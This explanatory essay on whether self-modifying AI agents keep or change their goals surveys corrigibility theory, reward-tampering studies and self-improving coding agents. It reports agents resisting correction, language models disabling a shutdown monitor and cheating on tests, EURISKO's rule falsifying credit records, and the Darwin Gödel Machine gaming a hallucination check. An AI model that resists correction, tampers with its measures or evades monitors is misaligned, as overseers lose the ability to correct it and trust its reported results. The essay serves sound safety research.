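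TRUST can also tolerate small losses. If the designers set the tolerance at one percentage point, ten accepted changes that each lose 0.9 points would lower the score by nine points, and none would count as an error. Medical statisticians call this problem bio-creep, and Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 study of it in software for medical predictions. However, Gao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the final gain under further assumptions.

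Neither test can detect behaviour that the test cases don't bring out. For example, if the company tests the planner only on days without hospital deliveries, it won't find out that the planner neglects hospitals. A proof that the planner always ranks plans by the company's rule would cover days with hospital deliveries too.

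## Would an agent want to change its goal if it could?

Locks, proofs and tests all limit what the scheduler can do to its goal. They might matter less if the scheduler would never choose to change it. (To say that an agent "wants" something here means only that the action scores highest under the rule by which the agent picks its actions.)

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. An agent picks the actions that best serve its present goal. Future results depend partly on its future actions, which will serve whatever goal it has then, so its present goal is usually better served if the agent keeps it. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) uses chess as an example. An agent whose goal is to play good chess should resist a change of goal that would make it play less.

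In a 2008 talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro gave the example of a book-loving agent that a malicious arsonist talks into burning books. The agent would then work against everything it had wanted before. A subtle change of goal harms an agent for the rest of its existence, just as a faster algorithm benefits it for that long. Omohundro therefore expected such agents to write out their goals explicitly and to study themselves in detail before changing anything, so on his view introspection helps to keep a goal fixed.

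Omohundro allowed three exceptions:

- *A goal about itself.* If an agent's utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function equals zero, it should set the stored function to zero.
- *A goal that takes up a lot of memory.* The agent might delete parts that it never expects to use.
- *A goal that other agents can see.* An agent might add a taste for costly revenge and show it to its rivals, to deter them from attacking.

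Omohundro thought the first two unlikely in practice. The third is more plausible, and *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) develops the game theory behind such cases. The delivery company does something similar when it offers a second van if the scheduler starts counting fuel. In both cases, someone else treats the agent differently because its goal has changed.

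### Three ways to value a change

Omohundro's argument takes for granted that the agent thinks about its future in a particular way. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what happens if it doesn't. In their model, an agent's action at step t has two parts:

aₜ = (wₜ, uₜ₊₁)

Here wₜ is what the agent does in the world, such as sending the van out on plan A, and uₜ₊₁ is the utility function it will have at the next step. If uₜ₊₁ is the same as uₜ, the goal stays the same. A second version of the model lets the agent replace its policy, the rule that picks an action after each possible history. In both versions, the agent can make any change at any step. Real agents have less power, but if an agent that can change its goal freely doesn't, a more limited one shouldn't either.

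Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of calculating Q, the value of an action. The agent takes the action with the highest Q. In the formulas, h is the history up to and including the result of this step, and E is the average over the possible results. V is the value of everything that comes later, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less.

- **Hedonistic:** Q = E[uₜ₊₁(h) + γV(h, π)]. The agent judges each result by the utility function it will have next.
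- **Ignorant:** Q = E[uₜ(h) + γV(h, π)]. The agent judges everything by its present utility function, and assumes that its present policy π will make all the later choices, whatever it has just installed.
- **Realistic:** Q = E[uₜ(h) + γV(h, π′)]. The agent also judges everything by its present utility function, but it takes into account that the later choices will come from π′, the policy it will have after the change.

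Suppose the scheduler may replace its score with a constant 100. It has two days of deliveries to plan, and each day plan A would be 10 minutes late and plan B 25 minutes late. If every plan scores 100, the plans tie, and suppose that tomorrow the planner would find B first and keep it. Leaving out the discount, the scheduler values its two options like this:

| Value function | Keep the rule | Install the constant 100 | Choice |
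|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | -10 - 10 = -20 | 100 + 100 = 200 | Installs it |
| Ignorant | -10 - 10 = -20 | -10 - 10 = -20 | Either |
| Realistic | -10 - 10 = -20 | -10 - 25 = -35 | Keeps the rule |

The hedonistic scheduler compares scores under two different rules, and the constant scores higher because lateness can never score above zero. The ignorant scheduler uses the right rule but wrongly predicts that it would still pick plan A after the change. Only the realistic scheduler predicts that the change would delay customers by another 15 minutes.

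### What the theorems say

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem for each type of agent.

For hedonistic agents, a policy of always installing a utility function that returns 1 for everything has the highest possible value, because 1 is the maximum utility in the paper's model. In the paper's example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its utility function to "return 1". The program then has no reason to win at chess. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving, so that nobody can change the function back.

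An ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in what they install at some step. It therefore has no reason either to change itself or to avoid doing so, so it may damage itself by accident.

The theorem for realistic agents says that if the first policy, π₁, is the best one according to the first utility function, then at every later step

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)).

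Whatever policy the agent has by step t, it chooses as well by the original standard as it would have under the original policy. The proof is by induction. An agent that chooses perfectly by the original standard won't install a policy that would do worse in some situation that might arise, because this would lower the value of its current action. The new policy therefore also chooses perfectly, and the same reasoning applies to each later change.

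Everitt and colleagues conclude that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent's value function anticipates the effects of self-modification and judges the future by the current utility function. The theorem for realistic agents establishes the "if". For the "only if", the other two theorems show what can go wrong when one of the conditions is missing. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that foresees the effects of a change but judges them by its future utility function would also install "return 1". The "only if" means that harmlessness isn't guaranteed unless both conditions hold, since an ignorant agent may happen never to change its goal.

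A realistic agent can still modify itself. It may install a faster planner, or reword its rule as "zero minus total minutes late", because neither makes its choices worse. It doesn't need a penalty for self-modification, and such a penalty would be hard to write without also ruling out useful changes.

The theorem assumes that neither the world nor the utility function responds to the modification itself, which excludes the cases of the second van and the taste for revenge. It also assumes the agent knows what each change would do, so a realistic scheduler needs some way to inspect the planner it is about to install. The theorem covers only changes to the utility function, so a realistic agent might still tamper with the information the function receives.

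*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* objects that an agent doesn't fail to pursue its goal by giving it up, because from then on the goal is no longer its own. On this view, there is no moment at which giving up a goal is irrational. That may be right about what rationality forbids, but it doesn't change the prediction for a realistic agent. The scheduler has to choose to install the constant 100 while the old rule is still in force, and installing it ranks lower under that rule than keeping the rule.

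### Agents that make small mistakes

A realistic agent in this theorem always finds the best action. No real planner does. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, replaced this assumption with a weaker one: the value of the agent's choice is at most ε below the best available. Such an agent may still lose very little at first. But they show that by step t, the expected value of its future may have fallen short of what was possible by as much as

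min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ)).

The second term is the most any agent could lose, because it is the value of getting full utility at every step forever. The first term grows exponentially with t.

The growth comes from discounting. At step 1, the agent counts a loss of size δ at step t as only γᵗ⁻¹δ. An agent that may be wrong by ε today can therefore install successors that will lose much more later.

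With a discount factor of 0.9 and an allowed error of 0.1, a perfect future is worth 10. The possible shortfall is 0.1 at step 1, 0.29 at step 11 and 0.82 at step 21. From step 45 it is the full 10. A scheduler could reach that limit by installing a series of successors that plan perfectly for 44 days and then choose the worst plan every day after that. Discounted to day 1, the loss is 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the allowed error.

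If the scheduler couldn't modify itself, the program that ran on day 1 would also make the choice on day 45. If that program is never wrong by more than 0.1, its choice on day 45 would be wrong by at most 0.1 too. With self-modification, only the first choice has to be nearly right, because other programs make the rest.

Imperfect knowledge doesn't have this effect. Tětek and colleagues consider perfect optimizers with a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world, or too heavy a discount on the future. Each can lose value, but neither time nor self-modification raises the limit on that loss. For instance, if the utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step, the agent loses at most 0.2 out of 10, whether at step 1 or step 1,000. Such an agent rejects any successor that looks worse by its own standards, which are nearly right.

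So the danger comes from dropping the assumption of perfect optimization. When ε is zero, Tětek and colleagues recover the earlier theorem, although they say it holds with probability 1 rather than without exception.

These are worst cases, not predictions about real agents. If the company really cared less about later customers, it would never count the loss as more than ε. The problem arises when designers discount the future only because planning far ahead is too hard, even though customers on day 45 matter as much as those on day 1. The model also includes nobody who could correct the scheduler on day 45.

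### Who may correct the goal?

A realistic scheduler might not let anyone intervene. Suppose it learns in advance that the company's hospital amendment will move the van from plan A to plan B, which scores 15 points lower by the present rule. Suppose it could also keep the dispatcher too busy to send the amendment, using a trick that makes the van 5 minutes later. Plan A would then score -15, which is still better than plan B's -25, so the scheduler would use the trick.

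Foresight and adherence to its present rule kept the scheduler from installing the constant 100, and they also make it resist the company. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and list resistance to modification as the main risk with realistic agents. Giving the scheduler read-only access to its goal wouldn't help, because it is trying to stop the company from changing the goal, not to change it itself.

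Forbidding the system to change its goal is therefore different from forbidding everyone to change it. Access controls can enforce either rule. A String that no code can replace binds the company as well as the scheduler, while a read-only view binds only the program that holds it. A realistic agent's motives don't follow this distinction. Under the scheduler's present rule, a change made by its owner is as bad as the same change made by a vandal.

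Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. At a minimum, it should:

- tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- not manipulate or deceive them
- repair safety measures that break, or at least report them
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

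None of this requires the agent to be able to write its own goal.

Learning that its programmers made a mistake would also not make the agent want to change its goal. If it maximizes U and learns that they meant to give it U*, it still uses U to evaluate the switch, so it rates the switch poorly. Leaving the agent uncertain about its goal may not help either. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that has to maximize people's inner satisfaction without knowing what satisfies them. It would find out whether stimulants or opiates work better, but it would still resist being turned off before it could drug everyone.

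### Removing the motive to resist

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) starts from an AI that people can destroy by pressing a detonator. This protects them poorly, because a clever AI that wanted to misbehave would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person holding it. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to being destroyed.

Soares and colleagues test a version of this on an agent with a shutdown button. It has a normal utility function, U_N, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets U_N. If somebody does, it gets U_S plus an adjustment:

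f = E[U_N if nobody presses] − E[U_S if somebody presses]

If normal work is worth 50 on average and shutting down is worth 20, the adjustment is 30, and the agent expects 50 whether or not somebody presses the button. It has no reason to give up anything to prevent or cause the press. After the press, the agent shuts down, because the adjustment no longer depends on what it does.

This fails in two ways. First, the agent won't make even the smallest sacrifice to ensure that its successors obey the button. If it writes software to control heavy machinery, it has no reason to include a shutdown command.

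The second, odder failure is that before the press, the agent acts as though the button will stay unpressed. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if the coin lands heads and 0 if tails, so just watching is worth 5. The agent could build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the agent values this option at 10 and builds the arm. An agent like this may arrange its own shutdown whenever things go badly.

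Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, go back to the agent's view of its own future. Their test case is a small grid world where the agent should collect diamonds, but its reward function wrongly favours rocks. Meeting the user corrects the function, and the agent can also alter the function itself by stepping on certain tiles. They compare three agents:

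- An ordinary agent that maximizes whatever reward it receives changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.
- An agent that judges by its current function and foresees how a change would affect its later choices avoids the user and collects rocks. This is the realistic agent under a new name.
- An agent that judges by its current function but plans as if it would never change neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles. The user corrects it, and it collects diamonds.

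The third agent resembles the ignorant one from 2016, whose indifference looked like a defect, but here that indifference allows the agent to be corrected. According to Everitt and colleagues, the choice of agent depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or that it lets the user change that function.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, tries to build the acceptance of corrections into the goal itself. The construction, which Hudson revised in August 2026, has three steps:

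1. Give the agent a free way to refuse changes that arrive through an approved channel. It then has no reason to pay for any other way of preventing them.
2. Work out what each action would be worth under the original goal if the agent refused.
3. Reward the agent by that amount as soon as it picks the action, whether or not it refuses, and add a small bonus for accepting.

With a bonus of 1, the scheduler's options under the hospital amendment look like this:

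| Option | Value under the original rule | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Plan normally and refuse the amendment | -10 | -10 |
| Plan normally and accept it | -25 | -9 |
| Distract the dispatcher and accept anything that arrives | -15 | -14 |

The scheduler now plans normally and accepts. It must maximize only the immediate reward, because valuing later rewards would give it a reason to protect its goal again. The reward also arrives before the action takes effect, so changing the goal comes too late to increase it. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions, the agent has no incentive to tamper with its goal. The scheduler would therefore gain nothing from the constant 100.

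Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their prompts. The models had to pass coding tests, which they could do only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they meant to cheat. When the models learned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, this fell to 1%, but they still tried to cheat about 92% of the time. This is expected, because the transformation makes a goal correctable without making it any better.

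The construction has other limits. Interfering with the approved channel has to leave the agent at least slightly worse off. To make the agent build only corrigible successors, the designers need to know which actions would create incorrigible ones. And results from prompting a model are weak evidence about what would happen if developers trained one on the transformed goal.

The wider question remains open. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved design problem. It also discusses Paul Christiano's more hopeful argument that training a system to defer to people could make corrigibility self-correcting, but identifies no result that settles the matter.

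Accepting a correction may not be enough if the agent can no longer learn from it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes how this could happen to a system that edits how it learns. Each edit may improve its performance while widening the range of behaviour it can learn. Eventually, a limited number of corrections may no longer be enough for it to learn what to do in new cases. The company could then correct the scheduler's treatment of one hospital without changing how it treats the next.

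### Barriers and motives

A barrier won't stop an agent that wants to change its goal if the agent is capable enough to find a gap its designers missed. Omohundro expected a powerful system to treat any barrier to self-improvement as one more problem to solve. If it couldn't change its own code, it might build a second agent, or write an interpreter and change the programs that run on it. Soares and colleagues raise a similar objection to penalties for deception, which give the agent a reason to look for ways to mislead people that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". Even if the agent finds no loophole, its designers have built something that searches for ways to harm them.

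This objection applies less to a weak system. A scheduler that can only reorder visits can't write an interpreter, so keeping its goal in a separate process may be enough protection.

Without a barrier, an agent's lack of motive to change its goal doesn't protect the goal from changes that happen for other reasons. A scheduler indifferent to its rule has no reason to delete "minus", but it also has no reason to check that a faster planner won't overwrite the rule by mistake. Another program or an intruder could also change the rule. The theorems about motives describe agents that maximize a known formula, which a trained system may do only roughly. Tětek and colleagues' result shows how much damage a rough maximizer could do if it can replace itself.

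A barrier helps in these cases. If the scheduler can't replace its rule, its evaluator or the way it picks a plan, the program choosing on day 45 still aims at short delays, and small errors on day 1 can't lead to a program with a different aim taking over. The barrier can also be much weaker when the agent has no motive to cross it, because it only has to stop accidents. Read-only references like those in Pharo would stop most of them.

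A corrigible scheduler needs one barrier at the approved channel for amendments, because it accepts any amendment that arrives there, including one from somebody who has stolen the dispatcher's password. Hudson warns that corrigibility could let a few people use a system for their private ends, and that its owners must decide carefully who may use the channel and what they may change. For the delivery company, that means having the launcher check who sent an amendment before applying it to the rule.

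## What have self-modifying AI systems done with the measure they are judged by?

EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat began planning in 1976 and ran at Stanford University, could at first change its own measure of success. It searched for new ideas in areas such as set theory, chip design and a war game, and for better heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided the search. Lenat (1983) explains in *EURISKO* that he stored these rules in the same format as the ideas they worked on, so a rule could examine and change other rules or itself.

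Each idea or rule was a "unit", a record with named slots. One slot held the unit's worth, a number from 0 to 1,000 that rose or fell as the unit proved useful or useless. Another slot recorded which person or rule had created the unit. Even the loop that chose the program's next task was a set of units that the program could edit.

Lenat reports three benefits from storing the loop this way. EURISKO could explain to a user what it was doing and why, detect when a supposedly quick test took longer than the full test it was meant to avoid, and detect that it was probably in an infinite loop. All three came from reading the loop. Lenat had originally wanted the program to improve the loop by rewriting it, but this "always resulted in bugs".

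### A rule that took credit for others' work

One of the first rules that EURISKO created, H59, soon had a worth close to the maximum. Lenat couldn't see what was so good about it until he watched it run. Whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) gives a slightly different account, in which the rule looked for the concepts with the highest worth and entered its name as their creator.

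In both accounts, the rule didn't change its own worth directly but falsified the record EURISKO used to calculate it. The delivery scheduler would do the same if it left its evaluator alone and changed the records of how many minutes late deliveries were. So making the worth slot read-only would not have stopped H59. Lenat couldn't just make the creator slot read-only either, because something had to fill it in whenever a rule created a unit.

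Lenat found this kind of trick hard to prevent, because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code, including any safeguards he added. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system couldn't modify.

Protecting the scoring doesn't prevent every kind of damage. Another of EURISKO's rules was to delete all machine-made rules, on the grounds that they were terrible. By luck, this rule was among the first that EURISKO deleted.

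EURISKO also got high scores without tampering. Lenat won the national tournament of the war game Traveller in 1981 and 1982 with fleets it designed. In the game, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, for instance from 370 to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew. Lenat was happy with such loopholes because the aim was to win the game, but he noted that they might have little use in real naval design. A score can measure the wrong thing even when protected code stops the program from changing it.

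Lenat acted as a second evaluator outside the program. He reviewed its results about every 12 hours of running time, removed rules he thought were wrong, and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the tournament win.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Some modern AI agents can rewrite the ordinary code around their language model.

Gödel Agent, which Yin and colleagues published in 2025, modifies its own code while running. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes its method as monkey patching, which means replacing parts of a program in memory without restarting it. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, much as EURISKO could edit its control loop.

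The Darwin Gödel Machine works on copies instead. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, start with one simple agent and keep an archive of its descendants. Each round goes like this:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have had few descendants.
2. The parent's logs from earlier benchmark tasks serve as the basis for proposing one new feature.
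3. The parent adds this feature to a copy of its own Python code.
4. The copy attempts a set of programming tasks, and the benchmark's tests determine its score.
5. If the copy runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The agent may read its own code and logs, and edit its tools, its prompts and the way it organizes its work. It can't change the frozen language model or the outer program that keeps the archive and picks parents. In the terms used for the scheduler, each round produces a successor and leaves the parent unchanged.

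After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some of the improvements were practical. For example, the first agent could only view or replace a whole file, while later agents could work on a few lines. They also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best.

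Much of this improvement was real, because it carried over to tests not used in the search. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the first agent. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave both agents a newer language model, the first agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the best one solved 59.5%.

In a side experiment on reducing hallucination, however, the system raised its score by interfering with the check that detected hallucinations. The fixed outer program didn't prevent this, so a designer has to protect every part of the measurement, including any check that runs alongside the agent's code.

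Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and recorded every change. These precautions limit the damage an agent can do and help people trace it afterwards, but they don't ensure that the agent earned its score honestly. For future systems, the researchers suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest. Lenat had protected part of EURISKO from modification more than 40 years earlier.

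### Evaluators that change under control

Keeping the evaluator fixed has drawbacks too. Some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no automatic test. An agent can also learn to satisfy a fixed evaluator. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) had an AI writer produce papers for a fixed AI reviewer. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the validation set, far above the acceptance rate for papers by people. The writer had become good at satisfying the reviewer without altering it.

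In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, evaluators evolve along with the agents they judge:

1. The system freezes one evaluator for a period called an epoch. This evaluator scores every agent whose task has no other test.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces rival evaluators and tests them on an "anchor", a fixed set of examples with known answers. For paper reviewers, these are papers that people have already accepted or rejected.
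3. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on the anchor. A tie leaves the current one in place.
4. After a replacement, the system erases all scores that depended on the old evaluator, because they came from a different measure.

The agents share a workspace where they can edit almost everything, including the evaluators' instructions and the procedure for making improvements, but they can't edit the program that runs the tests and records the scores. The component that makes the edits never receives the results that decide which versions survive.

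The delivery company could do something similar with 100 past days for which a dispatcher has marked the better of two plans. A new evaluator would replace the old one only if it agreed with the dispatcher more often. An evaluator without "minus" would prefer the later plan every time, so it would fail.

A rival evaluator might do well on a few examples by luck, so the system compares cautious estimates of accuracy. If an evaluator gets S examples right and F wrong, its estimate is the 5% quantile of the distribution Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), which is roughly a value that the true accuracy has a 95% chance of exceeding. An evaluator that gets 9 out of 10 right receives about 0.64, and one that gets 90 out of 100 right receives about 0.84.

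Iacob and colleagues also calculate how much worse a new evaluator can be than the one it replaces. To replace the old evaluator, the new one must have an estimated score on the anchor that is at least as high. If each estimate is within η of the true score, the new evaluator can be at most 2η worse, because the old one's score may be underestimated by η and the new one's overestimated by η. With errors of up to 3 percentage points, a new evaluator that appears better could therefore be up to 6 points worse.

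The anchor has the same role as Milawa's original proof checker. Every new evaluator has to meet the same outside standard, so the standard doesn't drift from one evaluator to the next. A Gödel machine, by contrast, judges a new goal by its current one. But the anchor relies on people's past decisions on papers, which are a weaker standard than a proof, and an evaluator may agree with them for the wrong reasons.

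Iacob and colleagues sometimes change the standard on purpose. One AI reviewer had accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate for human-written papers. To correct such a bias, the system can collect AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted and reward later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of each kind, but its accuracy on human-written papers fell from 84% to 80%. The designers chose this trade-off, which the agents could not have voted for.

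On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, this system's coding agent solved 82.1% of the 28 tasks held back for the final test. An agent from a similar search with a fixed evaluator solved 75%, a difference of only two tasks.

It is also unclear how much the changing evaluator contributed. The search had replaced its code reviewer three times before it produced the winning agent, and the reviewers up to that point accepted nearly all code, whether or not it worked. Only the final reviewer, which came after that agent, could tell working code from failing code reasonably well, accepting 35% of the working code it saw and 20.8% of the failing code. The search may have benefited more from improving the coder and the reviewer at once, since 83% of the accepted code changes affected both roles or parts they shared.

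### Improvement without a score

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can improve without a score, which would leave it no score to tamper with. The method, ELITE, gives a language model the agent's current code and asks for seven improvements. The agent makes each improvement in a separate copy, compares the copies, looks for changes that work well together, and combines them into one new version.

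Simple automatic checks reject a version that doesn't run or that breaks certain rules. No version attempts a benchmark task until the process is over. Ren, Rong and colleagues compared the results with those of the Darwin Gödel Machine and a later system of the same kind, the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Both used SWE-bench Pro scores to guide their search. The table gives the percentage of tasks each method solved with one of the two language models, averaged over three runs.

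| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |

The two systems that used scores did slightly better on the benchmark that supplied the scores and hardly improved on the others. ELITE improved on all three. This suggests that much of the other systems' gains was specific to one benchmark, although the original Darwin Gödel Machine experiments had found better transfer. The samples were small, with 50 or 60 tasks per benchmark.

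With the score removed, the language model still judges which changes look useful, and it may be wrong. In one run, performance fell after two of the five accepted updates, and ELITE had no way to detect the drops. Removing the automatic checks lowered the average across the three benchmarks from 76.1% to 52%, below the starting agent's 62.7%.

### Instructions and barriers

ELITE prompts its agent not to modify tests, the evaluation system or the program that controls the evolution. This works only if the language model follows the instruction. A barrier, such as keeping the evaluation code in a separate process that the agent can't write to, would block edits even if the model misread or ignored its instructions.

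Ren and colleagues used technical safeguards as well as instructions. Each copy ran in its own container, an isolated environment that ELITE deleted afterwards. One of the automatic checks rejected any copy in which the agent had changed files outside the permitted area. This barrier is slightly different, because the agent can make the forbidden change but the changed copy can't become part of the next version.

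In the run they examined most closely, the checks rejected 7 of 48 copies. One had changed a file outside the permitted area. The other six were false alarms from a check on data types. Strict checks can therefore reject harmless copies, just as comparing an evaluator's text with an approved version rejects harmless rewrites.

It is difficult to list everything a barrier has to cover. H59 tampered with a record of credit, and the Darwin Gödel Machine tampered with a check for hallucination. Neither needed access to the program that chose which versions to keep. An instruction can cover cases the designer hasn't listed, because a language model can apply "do not interfere with the evaluation" to a file that nobody thought to protect. The instruction is therefore worth giving as well, but a designer who needs a score that hasn't been tampered with shouldn't depend on it.

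### Goals in trained networks

In the Darwin Gödel Machine and ELITE, only the code around the language model changed, not its weights. A goal is harder to separate from the rest of a program when both are in the weights.

Suppose the delivery company replaces its scheduler with a neural network. During training, the network proposes plans, and an evaluator scores them by the rule "score = minus total minutes late". A training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make high-scoring plans more likely. After training, the company can run the network without the evaluator or the rule. The weights don't contain the rule as a line of text, and many of the weights that lead the network to prefer punctual plans may also help it find short routes.

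The company can make the whole file of weights read-only, which fixes whatever goal the network has. But this also fixes everything else, so the network can't learn to search faster. The earlier designs avoided this by locking the evaluator and leaving the planner open to change, whereas a network has no boundary between the two. Most language models have only partial access to themselves, but even full read access wouldn't solve the problem, because the weights are a long list of numbers with no statement of the network's goal.

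A network's behavior may also differ from the rule used to train it. In one experiment by Iacob and colleagues, AI agents wrote reward functions, which are rules for scoring a simulated four-legged robot during training. A separate program trained a network on each reward and then measured the robot's performance by a fixed standard that didn't depend on the reward. The agents came from ten searches, five of which had used a fixed set of walking tasks. When the agents from these five wrote rewards for jumping, the rewards from only three of them produced a robot that jumped. The rewards that failed may just have been bad, but the text of a reward function wasn't enough to show what the robot would do.

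A network still in training affects its own weights without needing permission to write to the file, because the training algorithm uses the network's outputs to decide what to change. The algorithm is like the maintenance program that could edit the goal but took suggestions from the scheduler. Biba's strict rule would forbid the algorithm to read the network's outputs, so the company couldn't use the network's own plans to train it.

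Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that future agents could rewrite the script that trains their own language model. The reward rule in that script would again be text, and an agent that could edit it could give its successor a different goal by deleting a word. The designers could put the rule out of the agent's reach, as the launcher does for the scheduler, but the model's answers would still influence how training changed it.
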